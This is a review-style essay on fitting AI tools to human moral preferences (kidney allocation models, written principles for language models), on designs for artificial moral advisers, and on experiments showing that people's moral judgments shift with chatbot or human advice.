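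They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate a score for each patient from these choices. In this model, the probability that a respondent chooses a patient with score p_i over one with score p_j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.24. The model therefore predicts that about 81% of respondents would choose the healthy one.

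Developers often write the model in terms of the logarithm of the score, s:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This form is convenient because the score s can be a sum of weighted features. Suppose the survey results give a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependant. A patient who would gain 5 years and has 2 dependants scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. A patient who would gain 10 years and has no dependants scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, so the model predicts a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62, that people would choose the patient with dependants.

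These weights imply that one dependant counts for as much as five years of life. Few respondents would have said so if asked directly. The 0.62 is also a prediction that people's choices would split 62–38, but a tool that always picks the higher score gives the same answer every time.

Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores do not measure moral importance, so scores of 1 and 0.24 mean only that people choose the first patient very reliably, not that saving that patient is four times as important. The survey also never asked people to choose between groups of different sizes, such as two patients of one kind and three of another, so the researchers did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose between ways of reaching that number.

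Even so, the scores made a large difference. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary and new algorithms each found a kidney for about 62% of patients. But the new algorithm matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind, whereas the ordinary algorithm treated them all alike. Almost all of the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. This suggests that errors in the exact scores matter little when the scores only break ties, but they could matter more in a tool that weighed two patients against one, because its choices would depend on the numbers themselves.

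Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, because online workers may not represent the public, and patients, donors and surgeons ought to have a say. The same technique can fit one person's values instead of a group's.

### People who change their minds

Fitting weights to someone's choices makes most sense if the person would choose the same way tomorrow. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people do by giving them the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people. Participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial cases. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

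Carelessness does not seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They were least consistent when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed on about 89%, so the limits of the fitting explain roughly half of the disagreement. Two models of different people agreed on about 73%. A tool fitted to a doctor's choices on one day might therefore predict her choices on another day only a little better than it predicts a colleague's.

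*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning (2024)* proposes one remedy, which is to ask people repeatedly and look for the views that last. But people sometimes change their minds for the better, and averaging their answers would treat those changes as noise.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 to look more closely at how people reach these decisions. The participants imagined they were helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features of patients should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs while explaining their reasons.

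Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while talking about it. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependants should count. Another had ruled out the hours a patient could work after the transplant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answer.

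A fixed weight cannot represent a view that changes during an interview. If a participant gives dependants no weight at the start and some weight at the end, an average describes neither view. The developers have to decide whether the tool should follow people's first reactions or their views after discussion. An ordinary survey hides this decision because it records only people's choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding interviews or group discussions to surveys. Their study had 20 participants, so it cannot show how common such changes are. The interviewer's questions probably prompted some of the changes, but that is not a defect if the tool is meant to reflect considered judgment.

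Fixed weights were also hard to fit to participants who did not change their minds. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many. One explained that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or to two. In the calculation above, if having any dependants adds 0.5 regardless of their number, both patients score 1.0 and the prediction falls from 0.62 to 0.50. Other participants thought dependants mattered only if they were young, so the weight of one feature depended on another. When the interviewers described several strategies, many participants said weighing features came closest to what they did, but they could not give precise weights.

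Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that allows for such rules. It first learns how a person simplifies each feature, whether by ignoring it, counting it only above a threshold, or giving each additional unit less weight. The rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. The model then combines the simplified features using a standard method such as the Bradley-Terry formula. On kidney decisions, it predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models, and its rules are easier for people to recognise as their own. It still learns from past choices, so someone who later changes her mind would need a new model.

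### Training on written principles

All these methods need someone to describe the situation in terms the program can use, such as a number of dependants or a score for autonomy. Most programs could not apply even a rule as simple as "don't lie", because they could not recognise a lie. In 2016 Greene and colleagues thought applying ordinary moral rules would require something like general intelligence. Large language models have largely removed this obstacle. A clinician can describe the bed case in her own words, and a model can apply a principle that its developers also wrote in ordinary language.

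Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced one way of doing this, called constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers to further requests, an AI system judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model further. The procedure resembles the kidney surveys, except that an AI system applying a written principle replaces the respondents. OpenAI has used a different method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

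The documents include guidance on moral advice. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that relies mostly on judgment but includes a few absolute prohibitions, much like the mixture of soft and hard constraints that Greene and colleagues proposed. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, approach them with humility, and be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people. OpenAI sets out its aims in its Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI asked models to describe the main positions fairly when a question is contested, but to state clearly that things like slavery and genocide are wrong. A model that followed either document would probably explain the arguments for A, B and C to the clinicians before favouring any of them.

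A written principle shows what the developer intends, but the model may not follow it, because training can fall short and words such as "fair" leave a lot to interpretation. No one can trace a model's answer back to a clause and the cases behind it, as a user of the Andersons' program can. Even when a model cites a principle in its explanation, that principle may not have produced the answer. The main way to check whether a model follows a principle is to test how it behaves.

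In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested language models on choices about who should get a kidney, taken from earlier studies of people. The models, since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini. Each model went through a set of 14 choices 60 times. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed from people and from each other over dependants. When nothing else differed, most people favoured the patient with more dependants, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, a preference that probably no one at Anthropic wrote down as a principle.

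The models were also much more uniform than people. Across the 14 choices, about 17% of the human answers went against the majority. For most of the models, including GPT-4o, the figure was below 5%, and for one it was 0.2%. Part of this gap arises because the comparison is between many different people and one model answering repeatedly. A single person who answered the same question 60 times would also be fairly consistent, as Boerstler and colleagues found with ten sessions. The uniformity still matters in practice, because one model may advise thousands of hospitals, while thousands of clinicians would disagree with each other.

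The models also rarely chose an undecided option, such as flipping a coin, when the researchers offered one, while people chose it far more often. A model can therefore give a firm answer to a question that divides the public, and a clinician who sees only that answer cannot tell that the case was close.

Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, though their uncertainty still did not match people's. As with the kidney surveys, the developer has to decide whose choices to use and whether to collect them before or after those people have discussed the question.

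## Should a moral adviser give verdicts or ask questions?

An artificial moral adviser is a system meant to help people decide what is morally right. After choosing its values, the developer still has to decide whether it should recommend an action, present arguments or just ask questions. Philosophers proposed the main designs between 2015 and 2019, before chatbots could discuss moral problems fluently. Many people now use ordinary chatbots as moral advisers. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 adults in Britain and the United States, and 45% said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week.

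### One dilemma, three advisers

One dilemma in that study is a good test case. A woman, here called Lena, must decide whether to go to her best friend Maya's 30th birthday party or stay at home and work. Maya has spent months planning the party and is anxious about it, and she has always turned up for Lena's big moments. But Lena is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday.

*Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposed an assistant that Lena would set up by ranking a list of values. It would monitor her body, state of mind and surroundings for anything likely to impair her judgment, such as lack of sleep, hunger or noise. It might warn her that she has hardly slept, remind her that she ranked friendship above success, and recommend the party. Savulescu and Maslen argued that this would increase her autonomy by helping her overcome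 her psychological limitations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) argued that the assistant was too weak to guide what people do. Klincewicz wanted a machine that would try to persuade Lena with arguments from moral theories such as utilitarianism.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) started from the observation that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw a cup in the wrong bin because she has no time to find out which bin goes to an efficient recycler. Their model was the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows every non-moral fact, can consider all of them at once, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. For Firth, a moral statement is one to which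 such an observer would react in a certain way, for instance with approval.

Giubilini and Savulescu made one change to Firth's observer, replacing its single point of view with the user's own principles. Their adviser's advice therefore always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It could find out how much work the presentation needs, then tell Lena that by her own principles she ought to go. It could also rank the alternatives, such as going for an hour. If she didn't know her principles, it could work them out from her answers to a set of questions, or she could pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts. She could also share it with close friends, so that it took Maya's values into account as well.

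In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) objected that both designs leave the user too passive. Lena can accept or reject the recommendation without understanding how it follows from her values. If the machine stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before she used it.

In their own design, the user starts the conversation and makes the final decision. Lena might begin by saying that she will stay at home because Maya will understand. The assistant would ask what makes her think so, whether that is her best reason, and whether it fits something she said earlier about never letting friends down. It could supply facts, point out vague words and faulty logic, and warn her when tiredness might be affecting her judgment. Once she had made a decision, it could help her act on it. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*,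 Lara later expanded the design into a conversational program called SocrAI.

| Design | Whose values does it apply? | What does Lena receive? | What does she still have to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring assistant | Lena's, as she ranked them | Warnings about her state of mind, and a recommendation | Accept or reject it |
| Modified ideal observer | Lena's, or a tradition's that she chose, within limits that experts set | A verdict, perhaps with ranked alternatives | Accept or reject it |
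| Socratic assistant | None chosen in advance | Questions, facts and objections | Work out the answer |

A general-purpose language model can play any of these roles if the user asks it to. Some researchers also build dedicated systems, such as the one in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which combines several language models. Developers have to choose how a model behaves when someone in Lena's position simply asks what to do.

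### The case against moral deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral judgment because the adviser gave it, not because one sees the reasons for it. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains the difference with an example. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she can take his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she turns round and sees the rain. Either way she learns that it is raining, but in the first case her knowledge depends on Rahij's reliability and in the second on her own eyes.

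Several philosophers think deferring to others about morality is problematic in a way that deferring about the weather is not, and Landes and colleagues bring their arguments together. Alison Hills argues that someone can learn from an authority that it is wrong to steal from a friend without understanding why. She then won't know what to think about a new case that is only partly like theft, and she can't justify herself to anyone else. If Lena goes to the party only because a program recommended it, she has learned nothing that will help when her sister's wedding clashes with a job interview. She also lacks answerability, since all she can offer Maya or her boss is the program's verdict.

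Robert Howell argues that deferring to a moral adviser does not build character. It may lead a person to do what a virtuous person would do, but it doesn't give her the practice that virtues require. For example, someone who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend told her it was right does not appreciate what was wrong with eating meat. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to each other to use their own moral judgment. A community finds its mistakes because many people are thinking, and someone who always defers leaves that thinking to others. This argument is stronger against deferring to machines than against deferring to priests or parents, because one model can advise millions of people and few of them would notice if it was wrong.

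Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. This is often compared to the effects of satellite navigation, and Landes and colleagues cite a study that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. The comparison is suggestive, but it is not evidence about moral skills. People make small moral decisions all day without asking anyone, and this may keep them in practice even if they ask a chatbot about the hard ones. Losing moral skills would still matter more than losing map-reading, which a person can do without. In Vallor's view, someone who could not act justly or kindly without a machine would be diminished as a human being.

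### Wise friends and other people's interests

One reply is that people already defer. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that most people have asked themselves what someone they admire would do. If it is reasonable for an exhausted Lena to trust a sensible friend on Friday night, it is hard to see why trusting a reliable program would corrupt her. This reply works against a blanket ban on deference, but less well against the worry about habit. A friend may get tired of the questions, or tell Lena that she ought to know the answer by now. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, note that an always-available device would lack a good human mentor's sense of when to stop helping.

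Another reply is that outcomes matter too. Most of the objections to deference concern the person who asks for advice, but the decision also affects other people. Maya wants her friend at the party, whether or not Lena grows morally by going. In the intensive-care unit, a patient who loses the last bed through a clinician's bad reasoning is no better off because the clinician reasoned for herself. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would therefore have little objection to an adviser that reliably improved decisions, but a Kantian would object strongly, because Kantians hold that moral action requires governing oneself by reason.

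Hills's argument still matters, though, because understanding also affects outcomes. A clinician who follows good advice without understanding it may decide badly later, when a case is unusual or the system is down. Deference therefore seems most defensible when the decision is rare, the stakes for others are high, the adviser has a good record and there is no time to think, and least defensible when someone will face the same kind of choice for years.

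### Giving reasons without claiming authority

A person can use an adviser's reasons without accepting its authority. If Lena asks for the best case on each side and finds one convincing, she has not deferred to anyone. Landes and colleagues argue that a source can help in this way even if it doesn't know what it is talking about. In one example, Rahij jokes to Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She knows he is joking, but she thinks back over the draft and finds a real mistake. Similarly, a language model doesn't have to understand morality or believe what it produces to point out a consideration that someone can judge for herself.

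They conclude that to improve people morally, developers should build "inspiration machines", which inspire people to think, rather than "authority machines", which tell them what to do. By their definition, something improves a person morally only if it improves her motivation to do the right thing for its own sake. Orders don't change her motives, even when she obeys and the result is good. Questions and arguments can change what she notices and cares about.

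Much depends on how moral improvement is defined. Someone who only wants to avoid hurting Maya this weekend is not asking for moral improvement, and might reasonably resent getting a lesson. Landes and colleagues argue from philosophy and do not test whether a Socratic adviser improves anyone's motives. They also warn that users who trust the adviser too much will treat its suggestions as orders, while those who trust it too little won't bother to think about them. Being questioned is also tiring, and people generally expect digital assistants to save them effort.

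Whether a moral adviser phrases its output as a question matters less than whether the user states her own view first, as Lara and Deckers propose, and whether the adviser gives reasons she can check. The question "Are you sure you want the steak and not the vegan pizza?" already implies a verdict. A statement that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can make the user see that this was her reason and that it is a poor one.

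### Doubts from psychology

Liu and colleagues doubt that advisers of the first two kinds would work with real people. Such an adviser needs fairly stable values to apply, but psychological research suggests that people reconstruct their values to fit the situation, and that framing and recent experience affect the values they arrive at. Boerstler and colleagues found similar instability when they gave people the same kidney choices repeatedly over two weeks. So if Lena ranks friendship first on a calm Sunday, that ranking may not express her "true" values any better than her panic on Friday does. Liu and colleagues add that this flexibility is partly useful, because it helps people respond to circumstances they did not foresee when they ranked their values.

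*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) accepts that earlier designs overlooked how often values change and how rarely people state them. It proposes a personalised language model that would infer a user's shifting values from her past views and decisions and help her know herself. This could keep the adviser up to date, but it would not show Lena whether her values had changed for the better.

Liu and colleagues' other main doubt is about how people use advice. Accepting or rejecting a moral recommendation is itself a moral judgment, open to the same biases that the adviser was supposed to remove. People tend to accept information that suits their worldview and attack information that doesn't. Liu and colleagues therefore expect users to follow advice they already agree with and ignore the rest, which would reduce the adviser to "self-reinforcing cheerleading". If the adviser also learned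 from the recommendations users accepted, it could make their prejudices worse.

They compare the user to a young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example who is torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he has a good idea of what that priest will advise, so by choosing the adviser he partly chooses the answer. Someone who picks a utilitarian or a Catholic version of an adviser does much the same.

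Most of the evidence for cheerleading comes from research on how people react to scientific facts and political questions, such as climate change and Brexit. Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's judgment when it matched their moral and political intuitions. Lena probably has no such fixed allegiance about birthday parties. People who ask for advice on personal matters are often undecided, which may make them more open to an unwelcome answer than someone defending a political identity.

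Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about a specialised adviser for doctors, because medicine has trained ethicists, plenty of records and widely shared principles. But they note that IBM's Watson recommended cancer treatments based only on disease-free survival, which left out what individual patients cared about.

### Can an adviser correct the values it applies?

An adviser that applies Lena's own values can correct some of her mistakes. It can show her that the presentation needs three hours of work, not ten, or that missing the party contradicts what she believes about friendship. But if she consistently puts her career above everyone else, the adviser will recommend staying at home every time, and so help her neglect her friends. Landes and colleagues conclude that such advisers help only people whose values are already right.

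Giubilini and Savulescu answer that unexpected advice can make people reconsider. For example, the adviser might tell someone who has adopted utilitarian principles that she ought to give away half her income. She might then decide that she has been too selfish and give away a third, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding and reject it. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgments about cases the search for "reflective equilibrium". The search is narrow if it stays within one moral outlook and wide if it compares different ones.

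This can happen, but the correction comes from her own reaction to the advice, and so from values she never entered into the adviser. A person whose instincts are as selfish as her stated principles will get selfish advice and find nothing odd about it. Giubilini and Savulescu concede part of this, admitting that the user judges the advice by the same moral criteria that produced it and that the process will not help people who lack a basic commitment to morality.

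They propose that experts choose moral filters for such people, to stop the adviser from recommending things like killing or stealing. Filters do correct the user, but only by applying somebody else's values. They can also clash with decent aims. For example, Liu and colleagues say a filter against racial discrimination might block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses. And a filter loose enough for people of every outlook to accept would do nothing about someone who merely neglects her friends.

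The Socratic assistant is better placed to challenge Lena's values, since it does not take them as fixed. Lara and Deckers want it to do this by comparing her judgment with the main positions in moral philosophy and with common sense, and by alerting her when she departs far from common sense. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that this check brings in substantive moral content even though the assistant presents it as neutral information. The choice of questions does too, since asking Lena how Maya will feel pushes her toward a different decision than asking what will happen if the presentation fails. The advantage of the Socratic design is that Lena can see this influence and respond to it.

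### What 121 people chose

Park and colleagues tested what people want from an adviser when its recommendation conflicts with its values. Each of the 121 participants completed a standard values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, including the one about Maya. Each dilemma opposed two values, such as caring for others and personal success. The researchers treated the option that matched a participant's higher-scoring value as the decision that fit her values. They then showed her replies from three advisers. A participant like Lena, who scored higher on caring for friends than on achievement, would have seen the advice below. The last column gives the share of choices across all eight dilemmas.

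| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and her reasons | Go to the party | A close friend should be there when it matters | 31% |
| Shares only her decision | Go to the party | Going shows that she can perform under pressure, which helps her reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her reasons | Stay at home | Exhausted, she would be poor company, and she can give Maya proper attention later | 40% |

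Participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced such a decision themselves. They most often chose the one that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, and its lead over the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view when it starts from what they care about. If so, people want more than approval, and an adviser could challenge a user's decision by appealing to the user's own values.

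There are other ways to read the result. The "opposite" adviser opposed the option that a questionnaire linked to the participant's values, because nobody asked participants what they would actually do. A participant who cares a great deal about her friends may still think that Lena should stay at home, in which case the "opposite" adviser agreed with her. When participants explained their overall favourite, the most common reason was that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. Ten of the people who gave that reason had picked the "opposite" adviser.

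The three-way choice may also have split the vote, because two of the three advisers recommended the same thing. Together those two received 60% of the choices. Test readers rated the difference between replies that made the same recommendation for different reasons at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who favoured the party may therefore have divided almost evenly between two similar advisers, leaving the third ahead. Between the two advisers that shared the participant's decision, sharing her reasons as well made no detectable difference.

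A less flattering explanation is that people like a respectable reason for doing what suits them. Most participants (88%) put concern for others above personal success, so in the four dilemmas about those values, the dissenting adviser usually recommended the self-interested option on unselfish grounds. In one reply, it advised taking a well-paid job at a company with questionable ethics to improve the company from the inside. Participants preferred this adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the other four, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

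In the next part, participants considered new tasks without seeing what any adviser would write, and could refuse all three. They could consult an adviser or let it act for them on six tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job candidates should advance. They also read messages from five friends who needed advice, and could let an adviser draft the reply. They refused every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about letting it act. Participants no longer preferred the dissenting adviser, as they had earlier, and did not reliably prefer either of the others.

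The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because the same people answered both questions about the same six tasks. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it involved different situations. People who most strongly prioritized some of their values over others refused more often to consult an adviser or let it draft. This complicates designs that apply the user's own values, because these people would be the easiest to build an adviser for.

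All these choices were hypothetical. They show which replies people find attractive when reading them side by side, and that people distinguish between hearing advice and handing over a decision, but not how many people would hand one over in practice. Participants saw the questions about consulting an adviser and letting it act on one screen, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. They also gained nothing by letting an adviser act, whereas a tired person with a difficult apology to write would avoid an unpleasant evening. Nobody had to follow the advice either, so a participant could pick the adviser that told Lena to stay at home even if they would have gone to the party in her place.

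## Do people follow moral advice from a machine, and why?

Park and colleagues asked people which adviser they would choose, while other experiments test whether advice changes what people judge to be right. Researchers usually give participants a dilemma, randomly assign them to read advice for one side or the other, and compare their judgments. Random assignment means the groups start with similar views on average, so a large gap between them afterwards must come from the influence of the advice, which can be strong even when the advice is bad.

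### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report the earliest of these experiments on ChatGPT, which they ran within a month of its release. They first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers on each side.

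A week later, Americans recruited online each read one of the answers before judging one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

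The advice shifted judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority's verdict. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no statistically significant difference, although the result in the bridge version was close to significant (p = 0.054).

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the two groups' accounts of what they would have thought without it differed according to which advice they had read. If people could discount the advice, these accounts would have been similar, so many participants must have adopted the advice and believed that they had held that view all along. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

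The study has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this exclusion, but people who pay less attention may be less influenced by advice. Nobody judged the dilemmas without advice, so the results show how much judgments differed between the two kinds of advice, but not how far either kind moved people from their own views.

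The contradictions are now mostly of historical interest. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the same two dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), cites evidence that newer language models answer moral questions more consistently. This consistency makes the models' influence more important, because their advice pushes all users in the same direction rather than in different ones.

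### Less trust, but similar influence

People generally say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) examined this mismatch in three studies in Britain. Landes also co-wrote the philosophical case for "inspiration machines". In Study 1, 189 people considered six everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

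The language model GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side of each dilemma. The selfish advice about the laptop called the online sale a fair opportunity and said the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice appealed to trust and integrity. Each participant read only one kind of advice, attributed either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. They then marked their judgment on a slider from −50 (fully selfish) to 50 (fully altruistic).

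People who read the selfish advice made judgments that were about 13 points more selfish. This gap did not differ detectably between advisers, even though participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference in influence, but larger studies had similar results. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice had an effect similar to an expert's. People who were especially afraid of being wrong followed both advisers more, but trust in AI did not predict who was influenced.

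Wolff compared human and AI advisers in four studies and found no meaningful difference between them in any study. In Study 2, which had the most cases (20 everyday dilemmas), both altruistic and selfish advice affected decisions. In Study 3, participants received advice from a human and an AI system at the same time. Most people followed the advisers when they agreed. When they disagreed, people chose based on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, not on who gave it. However, people may call advice helpful because they agree with it, so perceived helpfulness is weak evidence of why they followed it.

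### A chatbot that recommends potted plants

People can learn little about how good an adviser is from a label such as "ChatGPT", so in Study 2 Landes and colleagues gave 490 people direct experience of a chatbot before it advised them. Participants first answered several dilemmas, including one about either the laptop or a used car. The researchers then asked them to help test "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o with special instructions.

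Participants twice asked AdviceAI about a problem of their own choosing and then read its advice on another dilemma. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest answers that only looked useful. When one person in the second group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. After the two exchanges, this group rated the quality of its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while the group that got useful answers rated it at 38.

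Everyone then saw sensible advice that GPT-4o had written for Study 1 about either the laptop or the car, and answered that dilemma again. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply the following average changes, where a positive number means that answers became more altruistic.

| | After useful answers | After absurd answers |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic advice | +6.2 | +11.5 |
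| Selfish advice | −17.6 | −17.6 |

Altruistic and selfish advice moved people about 24 points apart after useful answers and 29 points apart after absurd ones. This difference could easily be chance. Given the margin of error, the absurd answers are unlikely to have reduced AdviceAI's influence by more than about 5 points.

In the study by Landes and colleagues, judgments moved towards the advice by about 13 points on average. The 18.5 points they report is the average size of all changes, including those away from the advice and the small differences that occur whenever someone uses a slider twice. Even 13 points probably overstates the effect on a typical dilemma, since the researchers chose the laptop and car dilemmas partly because advice had changed people's judgments of them in Study 1. For three of the original six dilemmas, advice labelled as coming from AI had made no significant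 difference.

Participants' ratings suggest that the absurd answers mattered so little because people judged the advice in front of them rather than the chatbot's earlier answers. A single sensible answer at the end raised the absurd version's rating from −33 to about 1, though this was still well below the useful version's 31.

### Do reasons add anything?

If people judge the advice itself, they might be responding to its arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this with 1,269 people in a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), which they later published as *Justification optional*. Participants faced one dilemma about sacrificing a life and read a recommendation with or without a short argument. Half the recommendations were attributed to ChatGPT and half to a human moral adviser. Participants accepted advice with an argument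 no more readily than advice without one, whichever adviser it was attributed to.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way to escape a dilemma. They may follow the recommendation and find reasons for it afterwards. If so, advice should make decisions feel easier, but Wolff's Study 1 offers little support for this. Across all the dilemmas, people who received advice found their decisions no easier, and were no more certain of them, than people who received none. For the hardest dilemmas, Wolff reports in the dissertation's results that advice made decisions harder, but in its discussion that advice made them easier.

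Landes and colleagues tested reasons differently in Study 3, with 663 people. This time AdviceAI first gave everyone useful answers and then recommended the selfish option, and only what followed the recommendation varied.

| Reasons | Text after the recommendation to sell the laptop online | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The extra $100 would be useful, and the uncle will probably understand | About 10 points more selfish |
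| None | A neutral description of the dilemma, to match the length | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd | Laptops can become sentient, and fortune-telling squirrels favour the sale | 7 points more altruistic |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons did much worse than no reasons, moving people away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, so they treat it with caution.

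Participants' own accounts did not match these results. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, even though their answers had shifted hardly any more than those of participants who read none. Most participants said AdviceAI had not affected their answer at all.

The changes were also modest. Across the groups given good reasons or no reasons, the average judgment fell from 25 to 17, so the average participant still leaned towards keeping the promise to the uncle. An influence of this size would mainly change the decisions of people who were nearly undecided.

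### Is this deference?

Landes and colleagues argue by elimination that participants were deferring to the adviser. If people relied on the adviser's reputation, the philosopher should have persuaded them more than ChatGPT, and the useful chatbot more than the absurd one. If the arguments convinced them, advice with good reasons should have persuaded them more than advice with none. If they simply accepted whatever they read, the fortune-telling squirrels would not have made the advice less persuasive.

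The remaining explanation is that people check advice for obvious faults and follow it if they find none. Landes and colleagues compare this to using code from a chatbot after checking only that it looks right. They call this rule "seems good enough", and it is what they mean by non-blind deference. They worry that people who defer may not develop moral understanding of their own.

The argument by elimination is weaker where it rules out reasons. A rough margin of error, calculated from the published figures, puts the added effect of good reasons between −1 and 7 points. A recommendation without reasons moved people by 7 points, so good reasons might add nothing or might double the effect. The follow-up by Krügel and colleagues makes a large added effect less likely, but it used a different kind of dilemma.

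Even if written reasons add nothing, people may still have been thinking for themselves. Anyone can see the case for selling the laptop online, because $300 is more than $200. A recommendation without reasons might prompt someone to look at the dilemma again and decide that the uncle wouldn't mind. She would then have changed her mind because of her own reasoning, like the biologist who finds a real mistake in her paper after a friend's joke. Philosophers would not normally call this deference.

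Participants' self-reports partly fit this reading, since they tended to deny that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. But people in these experiments were poor judges of what had influenced them, so their reports can't show whether the reading is right. A better test would use dilemmas in which the strongest reasons are hard to think of. If people were reasoning for themselves, adding arguments to the advice should then increase its influence much more than it did in the laptop dilemma.

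Study 3 also used only selfish advice. Some participants may have wanted the extra money and treated the recommendation as permission to take it. This would explain why the reasons hardly mattered, but not why altruistic advice also worked in Study 2.

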